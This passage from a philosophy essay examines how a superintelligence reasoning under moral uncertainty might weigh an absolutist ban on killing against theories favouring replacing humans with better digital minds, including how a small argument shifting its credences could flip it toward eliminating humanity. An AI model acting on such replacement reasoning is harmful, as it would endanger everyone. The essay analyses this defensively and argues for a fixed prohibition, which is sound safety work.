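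MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that absolutism may rank options without measuring the gaps between them. They would then use the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Suppose the superintelligence treats both theories as rankings. The absolutist ranks Reserve first, Halt second and Replace last, while the utilitarian ranks Replace first, Reserve second and Halt last. When the scores are weighted by credence, Reserve wins if absolutism has more than one third of the credence. If Halt is unavailable, absolutism needs more than half. This method avoids infinite numbers, but absolutism no longer protects humans when its credence is low.

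### Whether the protection would last

Theories that favor replacement can also give some goods a priority that no quantity of other goods can outweigh. Huemer shows that such priorities are common outside absolutist ethics. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures were better than any amount of sensory pleasure. Stuart Rachels argued that a moment of ecstasy is better than any duration of mild, "muzak and potatoes" pleasure. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music.

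If engineers could build minds with pleasures or achievements far beyond ours, views like these could place all human happiness on the lower level. The superintelligence would then have an overriding reason to use the humans' share for even one more such experience. Cardinal Newman's view that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering could also count against preserving us, because humans sin every day and digital minds might never do so, although killing us would presumably be a sin too.

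A reasonable agent should find an absolute ban on killing more likely than an infinitely strong duty to kill people and replace them with better minds, because prominent philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions and hardly anyone has defended such a duty. But if infinite stakes decide everything, the decision depends only on which credence is larger. Suppose the superintelligence assigns the ban a probability of two in a million and the duty one in a million. Someone who wanted humans gone could reverse its decision with an argument that raised its credence in the duty by two millionths, even if its other moral beliefs barely changed.

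Designers could prevent this by fixing the machine's credence in every such duty at zero. They would have to identify all of these duties in advance, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and make the machine ignore any evidence for them. It would be simpler to forbid the killing directly and keep that rule out of the calculation.
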